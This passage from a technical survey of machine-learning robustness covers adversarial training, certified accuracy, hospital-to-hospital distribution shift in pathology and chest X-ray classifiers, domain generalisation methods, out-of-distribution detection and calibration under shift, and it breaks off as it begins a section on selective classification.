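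In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this and said they had never meant to claim that defects can't cause adversarial examples. They argued that repairing the defects would not be enough, because fragile features would still be useful to a network without defects. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples did not fool other networks or teach them anything, as expected if attacks transfer because networks share fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the main findings and keeps the distinction, calling examples that don't use these features "adversarial bugs".

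### Adversarial training

The standard remedy is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the loss after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} loss(f_w(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The program attacks the current network, updates the weights on the altered images, and repeats. A feature that the attack can reverse no longer lowers the loss, so the network learns to give it little weight. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps per update. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly eight times as much.

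It also reduces accuracy. In the invented example, ignoring the fragile number lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%. The accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.3% to 90.8%, but the network was still 70.9% accurate under attacks of length 0.5.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares published robust networks with ordinary ones. Among networks of exactly the same design, those robust to attacks of length 0.5 were on average 4.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and those robust to a maximum change of 8/255 were 7.9 points less accurate. The average loss was 8.5 points on ImageNet (4/255) and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 (8/255). The comparison is approximate because the ordinary networks' accuracies come from other papers with their own training recipes.

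There is little reason to expect adversarial training to help much with natural distribution shifts. In Recht and colleagues' tests, an attack-resistant network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was almost exactly what would be expected of an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the original test set. Natural changes are also much larger than the ones the training covers. Brightening the lower half of a 224-by-224 image by 0.2 is a change of length 55, while Ilyas and colleagues' limit for images of this kind was 3. A shortcut such as grass behind a cow may even be a robust feature, because a tiny change to the image cannot replace the grass with sand.

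Fragile features can remain predictive under a natural distribution shift. The networks trained on images that looked mislabelled scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1 when the target labels were random, compared with 63.3% on the original test set. With shifted target labels, they scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1 and 43.7% on the original test set.

### Tested and certified accuracy

Tested robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after a set of attacks. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, measures it with a combination of attacks called AutoAttack. The result can be too high because a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. The organisers invite people to look for such attacks.

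Certified accuracy counts only images for which a proof rules out every attack within the limit. One kind of proof uses the Lipschitz constant $K$, the most that a score can change per unit of change in the image. If $K$ applies to the correct category's lead over each rival, no change shorter than

$$radius = \frac{\text{smallest lead}}{K}$$

can alter the answer. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain, a network with a controlled $K$ provides this guarantee in a single pass, without any search for attacks.

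A small enough $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid value, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024, which would make the radius too small to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore use weight matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so each has a constant of exactly 1. This allowed them to train networks with up to two billion weights.

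The table combines their best results with the best leaderboard entries in Bunzel's survey of July 2026. Accuracies are in percent:

| Collection | Change allowed | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6 | 75.3 | tested |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | tested |
| CIFAR-10 | length 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 | certified |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8 | 62.1 | tested |
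| ImageNet | length 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | certified |
| ImageNet | length 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | certified |

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so more recent networks may do better. Hu and colleagues' results are the best among certificates of their type, which excludes randomised smoothing. That method averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

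Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than 30 percentage points below tested accuracy, even though the certified figure allows slightly smaller changes to the images. Some uncertified images may be safe but lack a proof, and some images that passed the tests may be vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried.

### When the input margin and the score margin disagree

The score margin measures only the correct category's lead, while the input margin also depends on how steeply that lead falls as the image changes. Suppose one photograph has a lead of 6 that can fall by 60 per unit of change, and another has a lead of 1 that can fall by 2. If these rates stay constant, the input margins are 0.1 and 0.5, so the first photograph is easier to attack despite its larger score margin.

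Ilyas and colleagues' ordinary network had a positive score margin on 95.3% of the test images. But attacks of length 0.5 succeeded on all of them, so every input margin was below 0.5.

In a network with a fixed $K$, the certified radius is proportional to the score margin, so a larger score margin guarantees a larger minimum input margin. The true input margin can still be much larger than this minimum, because the scores may change more slowly around some images than others.

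## Tissue slides and X-rays from a new hospital

Medical images differ between hospitals because laboratories dye tissue differently, and scanners and patients vary. Unlike adversarial attacks, these differences are not chosen to do the most damage. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a set of ten tests with distribution shifts from practical applications. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, covers the move to a new hospital and contains the tissue slides on which networks with the same original accuracy scored anywhere from chance level to 95%.

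### Testing on a fifth hospital

The slides show lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Koh and colleagues took ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals and cut them into about 450,000 patches of 96 by 96 pixels. The classifier decides whether the central part of a patch contains any tumour. The researchers trained it on patches from three hospitals, used the fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested it on the fifth, which they picked because its patches looked the most different. Half of the patches from each hospital show tumour, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

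The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 convolutional network ten times with different random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on held-back patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The first figure is probably slightly too high because the held-back patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and the second because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest.

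To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the hospital being unfamiliar.

Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied between runs that differed only in the random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Some networks did well at every hospital, but they could not be reliably picked out by their accuracy at the first four. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, though the spread is larger than the one they found on pixelated photographs.

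Much of the difference between the hospitals' slides is in the staining. Pathologists dye tissue because it is nearly transparent, and the usual dyes turn cell nuclei purple and the rest pink. The shades depend on the laboratory's procedure and the scanner. Koh and colleagues cite earlier findings that staining was the main source of variation and that training on images with randomly altered stain colours closed the accuracy gap on a related version of these slides. Another common remedy, stain normalisation, converts all slides to one standard colouring.

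Every hospital here has the same share of tumours, so a hospital's colouring does not help predict the label. It can still cause errors by shifting a useful cue. In an invented example, a network classifies patches by how dark they are. At the old hospitals, darkness averages 0.4 for healthy tissue and 0.6 for tumours, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 is right 97.7% of the time. A new hospital uses a stronger dye that adds 0.15 to the darkness of every patch. Most of its healthy tissue now lies above the threshold, and accuracy falls to 58%.

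### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Most medical collections are not balanced like this, so the hospital becomes a cue. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, and the labels there included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

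The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But on each training hospital's images separately, its AUC was only 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. In the combined test set, most pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai and most images without pneumonia come from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861.

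The pooled network scored higher in Indiana than networks trained at NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). These comparisons are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The mixed data inflated the internal score, but these results do not show that pooling made the network worse elsewhere.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that networks use the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them, keeping the overall rate at 5%:

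| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on. This did not help on images from Indiana, where the network scored lower.

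Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that it relied strongly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Covering the token would not stop a network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A network could also separate Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two used different makes of scanner, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network trained at a single hospital could still use this kind of shortcut.

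Several published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a collection with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific articles, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

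To test whether the marks on the X-rays mattered, the researchers swapped the left/right markers of a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In the positive images the shoulders tended to be at the top edge, and moving a negative image's shoulders there raised the odds about 700-fold. These tests show that the networks used such cues, although each test covers only one or two images.

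DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at another hospital can overstate how well a classifier works. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam still did so at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the old hospital and the new one, a classifier can rely on it and still score well at the new one.

Better collections can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues took their positive Valencia images from one of these three. Networks trained on those images and negative ones from another Valencia collection still did badly on images from elsewhere.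 A collection that passes tests for particular shortcuts can therefore still contain others, or acquire them when combined with another collection.

### A bound on the error at a new hospital

In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that separates the possible causes of such a drop. Let $P$ be the distribution of images at the old hospitals and $Q$ the one at the new hospital, and let $F$ be the set of rules that the classifier could learn. For two categories, every rule $f$ in $F$ satisfies

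$$R_Q[f] \le R_P[f] + d(P,Q) + J$$

The error on the new domain is at most the error on the old one, plus a distance between the domains, plus the error of the best single rule for both:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_{g,h \in F}\left|\Pr_P[g \neq h] - \Pr_Q[g \neq h]\right| \qquad J = \min_{g \in F}\left(R_P[g] + R_Q[g]\right)$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the rate at which two rules disagree can differ between the two hospitals. If some pair of rules agrees on nearly every old image but on few of the new ones, $d$ is large. Measuring it requires images from both hospitals but no labels.

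The proof compares $f$ with the best joint rule, $g^*$. On a new image, $f$ can be wrong only if $g^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on new images at most $d$ more often than on old ones. On old images, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these error rates and $d$ gives the bound.

In the example with the stronger dye, suppose the possible rules are all the thresholds on darkness. The old error is 2.3%. The distance is 44%, mainly because few of the new patches are as pale as the old healthy tissue. The best joint threshold, 0.575, is wrong on 15% of patches at each hospital, so $J$ is 31%. The bound is 77%, while the true error is 42%. The bound is correct but useless, because guessing would have a lower error than 77%.

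If the network first subtracts each hospital's average darkness, the two distributions become identical and the distance between them falls to zero. $J$ then drops to about 5% and the bound to about 7%. Making domains look alike in feature space is appealing because it can reduce the bound in this way.

The same step can fail badly when the hospitals have different patients. If a set of features has exactly the same distribution at the old and new hospitals, any classifier that uses them must label the same fraction of patches as tumour at both. If half of the old patches show tumour but only a tenth of the new ones do, a classifier that is perfect at the old hospitals will therefore label half of the new patches as tumour, and at least 40% of its labels there will be wrong. Its old error and the distance are both zero, so only $J$ reflects this error.

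Equal proportions do not guarantee success either. A network could give the new hospital's tumours the features of healthy tissue, and its healthy tissue the features of tumours. The two distributions would match perfectly, but a classifier that was right on every old patch would be wrong on every new one. Measuring $J$ requires labels from the new hospital, which are usually unavailable.

### Matching features across domains

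Methods of this kind add a penalty to the ordinary loss. One of them, CORAL, compares the averages of the last-layer features and their covariances, which record how the features vary together:

$$\sum_e R_e[f] + \lambda \sum_{e < e'}\left(\|m_e - m_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e - C_{e'}\|^2\right)$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss at hospital $e$, $m_e$ and $C_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features there, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Domain-adversarial training has the same aim but uses a second network, which is trained to identify the hospital from the features. The main network is trained to classify the images and to increase the second network's error.

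If unlabelled images from the new hospital are available during training, the method can match them to the old ones, an approach called unsupervised domain adaptation. Otherwise, it can only match images from the training hospitals to each other, with no guarantee that images from the next hospital will match too. Researchers call this domain generalisation.

In DeGrave and colleagues' first collection, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so matching features between the sources would also remove the information needed for diagnosis. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) identify two common situations in which matching is unreliable: when there are few images from the new domain, and when a spurious correlation dominates the old one.

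### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, allows features to be distributed differently at each hospital. It asks instead that they have the same relation to the label everywhere. If $\Phi$ computes the features and $w$ is the last layer, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e[w \circ \Phi] \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e[\,\cdot \circ \Phi] \text{ for every } e$$

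Suppose a metal token agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of the images from one hospital and 60% from another, while cloudy lungs agree with the diagnosis in 80% at both. For a classifier that uses only the token, the best weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 at the first hospital and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 at the second, so no single weight is best for both. For one that uses only the lungs, the best weight is 1.39 at each. The condition therefore rules out a classifier based on the token but allows one based on the lungs.

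Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so the practical version uses a penalty. It multiplies all the scores by a number $c$, which starts at 1, and measures how quickly the loss at each hospital would change with $c$:

$$\sum_e R_e[f] + \lambda \sum_e \left(\frac{\partial R_e[c \cdot f]}{\partial c}\Big|_{c=1}\right)^2$$

Training adds a penalty if larger scores would lower the loss at one hospital and smaller scores would lower it at another. This penalty checks only one possible change to the last layer, so it is much weaker than the original condition. Even the original condition can't exclude a shortcut that is equally reliable at every training hospital, and with only three hospitals, such a shortcut can arise by chance.

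### Adapting at test time

The third approach leaves training alone and adjusts the finished network with unlabelled images from the new hospital. Many networks standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, using values from training. The simplest adaptation replaces these with values from the new images:

$$x' = \frac{x - m_{new}}{s_{new}}$$

With the stronger dye, this restores the original accuracy of 97.7% if half of the new patches show tumour. If only a tenth do, the new average is 0.57 instead of 0.65, because there is less dark tissue. Subtracting it leaves healthy tissue just below the threshold, and about a third of the healthy patches are classified as tumour. Accuracy is then 69%, compared with 24% without adaptation and about 98% with a well-placed threshold.

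Another method changes some of the weights to make the network's answers more confident. It minimises the average entropy of the probabilities $p_{ik}$ that the network gives to category $k$ for new image $i$:

$$\min_w \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. Minimising entropy is meant to move the network's boundary away from crowded regions, where its predictions for many similar images are uncertain. But a confident wrong prediction has the same low entropy as a confident right one, so the network could reach the minimum by labelling every patch healthy with complete certainty. Pseudo-labelling, which trains the network on its own predictions for the new images, has a similar weakness when many of those predictions are wrong.

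### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Koh and colleagues tried CORAL and IRM on Camelyon17-WILDS, as well as group DRO, with each hospital as a group. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs in percent. For the fifth hospital, the standard deviation follows the average:

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
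| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |

None of the special methods beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital. With ten runs each, the averages are uncertain by 2 to 3 points, so only CORAL is clearly worse than ordinary training. The two methods that did best at the fourth hospital did worst at the fifth, so results at the fourth are a poor guide for choosing between methods. For CORAL and IRM, the search over settings selected the weakest penalty available.

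Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with DomainBed, a common test-bed for domain generalisation. According to *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), DomainBed covers seven collections of images from several domains, and carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat many of the special methods. Earlier papers had often compared a new method with a weakly tuned baseline. They had also chosen settings in different ways, and choosing them with labelled images from the test domain gives a method an unfair advantage. DomainBed used the same search for settings and the same selection rules for every method.

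One reply is that DomainBed's tests and model selection may not suit the problem. In DomainBed, choosing a model by its accuracy on held-back images from the training domains worked better than choosing by its accuracy on a separate domain. Koh and colleagues found that using a separate domain worked equally well or better on their collections. They suggest that DomainBed has too few domains and that these differ too much from one another. For example, a model's accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to its accuracy on photographs.

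Dimitriadis and colleagues describe a distinction between diversity shift, where the test images are of a kind that training did not cover, and correlation shift, where a spurious correlation changes or reverses. IRM targets correlation shift, so a test that mainly changes the style of the pictures does not assess it fairly.

These objections have some force, but the special methods mostly gave no clear benefit on WILDS. Its wildlife training photographs come from more than 200 cameras, which should make it easier to find what stays constant between them. CORAL scored 32.8 on the wildlife photographs, ordinary training 31.0 and IRM 15.1, on a measure that gives rare and common species equal weight. The special methods clearly helped only on a collection of online comments, where the test measures accuracy on the worst subgroup and involves no new domain. Li and colleagues' generative classifier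 did much better than ordinary training on the Camelyon17 slides, but they call their results there noisy. Their ordinary networks also scored 8 points higher than those in *WILDS*, so the choice of network and settings can matter as much as a special method.

In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues asked the same question about systems that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ordinary training, on tasks such as recognising actions and diagnosing motor faults. They call the gains over ordinary training marginal and found that no method was consistently best. "Marginal" is a little harsh, because the best method for motor faults raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%. But the method that did best in several tests of action recognition came last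 on motor faults. None of the tasks used medical images.

### Large pathology models in 2025 and 2026

Pathology foundation models are trained on very large and varied collections of tissue images, but their features still strongly encode which hospital a slide came from. De Jong and colleagues (2025) found this in all ten models they tested in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. Classifiers could predict the hospital from the features more accurately than the tissue's origin or the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), classifiers identified the hospital correctly 93% to 99% of the time for all but one of the models.

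Features that identify the hospital cause harm only if the final classifier uses them, so De Jong and colleagues also examined classifiers built on these features. They traced the classifiers' errors to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. When a model places two slides close together because they share a stain or a scanner, a classifier can mistake one cancer for the other.

The robustness index takes the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image, and compares how often they share its biology with how often they share its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that its features reflected biology slightly more than the hospital.

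Kömen and colleagues later scored 20 models on a version of the index where 1 means full robustness, in a study that *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69, although other differences between the models could explain this. Accuracy still dropped at other hospitals after the researchers standardised the stains and corrected the features for differences between hospitals.

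Some researchers now retrain the models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten of them, including Virchow2, and evaluates them on PathoROB, a robustness test with 28 biological categories from 34 medical centres.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the COVID-19 pandemic that found a lack of models fit for clinical use. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason and adds that more data does not necessarily help. Its tools check a collection of X-rays before training and suggest which ones a person should review.

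## Images of things the classifier was never taught

When a classifier trained on cats, dogs and foxes is shown a toaster, none of its labels is correct, but softmax still produces an answer, sometimes a confident one. A patch of tissue from a new hospital, by contrast, still has a correct label, because it either contains tumour or does not.

Images that show one of the classifier's categories are called known, and all others unknown. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify the unknown images. A detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

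### The OpenOOD test

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a common test for about 40 detection methods. For networks trained on ImageNet, the known images are 45,000 of the ImageNet validation images. The unknown images are split into a near group and a far group. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group consists of iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

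ImageNet's categories are so diverse that it is hard to say which unknown objects resemble them. The researchers therefore grouped the collections by how badly existing detectors did on them, so scores on the near group are lower partly because of how the group was defined. They also set aside known and unknown images for choosing a detector's settings, because some earlier papers had chosen settings using the test images.

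ImageNet-O is a harsher test, made up of 2,000 images from categories outside the usual 1,000. These categories include "photosphere" and "verdigris", according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that the images were chosen because they fooled detectors built on a ResNet-50, so results on ImageNet-O show that confident mistakes exist but not how common they are.

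### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, and a detector flags images for which it is low. For the cat photograph from the first section, with class scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0, the highest probability is 0.67.

The energy uses the scores before softmax:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{s_k}$$

For the cat photograph this is −ln 11.11, or −2.41. A higher energy means a less familiar image. Suppose the toaster gets scores of 0, −1 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the toaster's highest probability is also 0.67. But its energy is −0.41, so the energy can distinguish it from the cat. However, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly reward a network for giving known objects higher scores overall.

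The third score measures how far an image is from the training images in feature space. Let $h$ be the image's last-layer features, $m_c$ their average over the training images of category $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance within categories. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category is

$$d = \min_c\,(h - m_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation by the usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has one of 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to $d$ in the first feature and 25 in the second. Computing $d$ for the cat requires its features, not just its three scores. A recent version, Mahalanobis++, first scales every image's feature vector to length 1. Other methods use the distance to the nearest training images, but they must store the training images' features.

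### Near and far unknowns

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the same measure as the AUC used for the chest X-rays. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 50%.

A second measure, FPR@95, has two definitions. OpenOOD sets the threshold to flag 95% of the unknown images and reports the share of known images wrongly flagged. Many other papers set the threshold to accept 95% of the known images and report the share of unknown images wrongly accepted. The figures below use the second definition.

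Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested detectors on 11 ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's five collections. The table gives averages in percent:

| Score | Near, AUROC | Near, let through | Far, AUROC | Far, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 77.2 | 73.2 | 85.2 | 53.6 |
| Energy | 71.8 | 73.4 | 78.5 | 56.7 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 64.0 | 92.3 | 34.4 |
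| VarRatio | 82.0 | 60.4 | 93.8 | 29.5 |

VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, divides the distance to the nearest category by the variance of the distances to all categories, so an image about equally far from every category counts as unfamiliar.

Even VarRatio misses 60% of the near unknowns. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images are near unknowns, it catches about 40 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 known images, or 495, so more than nine in ten of its warnings are false.

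A detector based on CLIP shows a similar gap between near and far unknowns. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.2% on NINCO and 96.7% on Textures.

The averages hide large differences between networks. The AUROC of the energy score ranged from 52.5% on one network to 90.4% on another. A more accurate network is not necessarily better at detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Among versions no more accurate than the original (76.2%), those with higher accuracy tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the more accurate versions, there was practically no correlation (−0.08). No detector was best for every type of training.

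A detector trained on examples of unknown images can do much worse on unknown images from a new collection. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to half of one unknown collection and tested it on the other half, which gave an average AUROC of 98.9% on ImageNet. When they fitted it to the other collections instead, so that the test collection was new to it, the AUROC fell to 91.7% and the share of unknowns let through rose from 5% to 35%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, which is worse than the 80.8% VarRatio achieved without any fitting. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single setting on OpenOOD's designated validation collection did not cause this problem.

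Detectors also tend to flag known objects in unfamiliar pictures. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the set of known images, the near AUROC of the highest softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. They count flagging a blurred dog as a mistake, since a person would still call it a dog. But the classifier was right on only 54% of this larger set, so some of those warnings would have been useful.

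### Empty lakes and forests

The Waterbirds classifiers relied on the background, and an image with no bird in it can have the same background. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and tested it on scenes of land and water without birds. The network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird".

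They compared these scenes with unrelated images, such as house numbers. The table shows the percentage of unknown images that each score let through when 70% of the training birds were on the matching background:

| Score | Land and water scenes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.7 | 47.5 |
| Energy | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4 | 0.8 |

The distance score detected nearly all the unrelated images but only about 30% of the scenes. The best score in the study, which records how features occur together, detected only 42% of the scenes.

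Ming and colleagues attribute the problem to the spurious correlation. With the energy score, the share of scenes let through rose from 60% when the background was uninformative to 74% when 90% of the birds matched it. That increase is uncertain because results varied by about 12 points between the four runs. The share of unrelated images let through rose more clearly, from about 19% to 51%. Even without any spurious correlation, most scenes were let through, probably because every training image contains similar scenery.

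*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Out-of-distribution detectors check whether an image has unusual features or leads to an unconfident prediction, but an image of an unknown object may do neither. For example, an empty lake can produce much the same features as a lake with a gull on it. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a detector designed for unknown spurious correlations and reports better results than earlier methods.

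None of these scores is guaranteed to work on unknown images from a new source. A threshold that accepts 95% of known images does so only while those images come from the same distribution.

### Calibration under distribution shift

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

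$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|acc_b - conf_b|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$, and $acc_b$ and $conf_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images at a confidence of 0.9, and on 60 of 100 at 0.6, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05. A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If ten categories are equally common, a classifier that always gives each category a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated.

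Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated. As a remedy, they proposed temperature scaling, in which they divide all scores by a number $T$ before softmax and choose $T$ using held-back images. With $T = 2$, the cat's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The ranking of the categories and the accuracy stay the same.

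In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well calibration holds under distribution shift by applying 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error on mildly distorted images but a considerably higher one on strongly distorted images. The method fits the temperature $T$ to the relation between confidence and accuracy on clean images, and distortion changes that relation.

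Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several separately trained networks, were best calibrated under strong distortion. If three networks each give 0.9 to a different animal and 0.05 to each of the other two, the average is 0.33 for each animal, so their disagreement lowers the confidence. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of templates in a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion.

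*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that newer networks, especially those without convolutions, were better calibrated and that their calibration deteriorated less under distribution shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the later networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with a calibration error of 0.038.

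On ImageNetV2, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The fall came partly from two errors cancelling out rather than from robustness. A shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which brings an underconfident network closer to being calibrated. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this effect. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE on the most strongly corrupted images by 0.034. The results also differed on biomedical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers in all four collections.

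Two papers suggest that large shifts remain a problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling left the ECE of a satellite-image model under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 0.55 for uncorrected ImageNet networks on sketches. A method designed for such shifts often brought it below 0.15, which is still a large error for someone who has to act on the probabilities.

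### Refusing to answer

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves the image to a person. Its coverage is the share of images that it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

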